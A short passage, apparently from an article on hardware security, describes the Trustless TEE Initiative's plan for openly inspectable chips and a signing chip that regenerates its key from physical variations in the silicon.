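The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to go further, with openly designed chips that outsiders can inspect without destroying them. Its signing chip would regenerate its key when needed from tiny physical variations in the silicon, rather than storing it. Probing tends to destroy those variations. Developing the signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the full TEE still needs a feasibility study.
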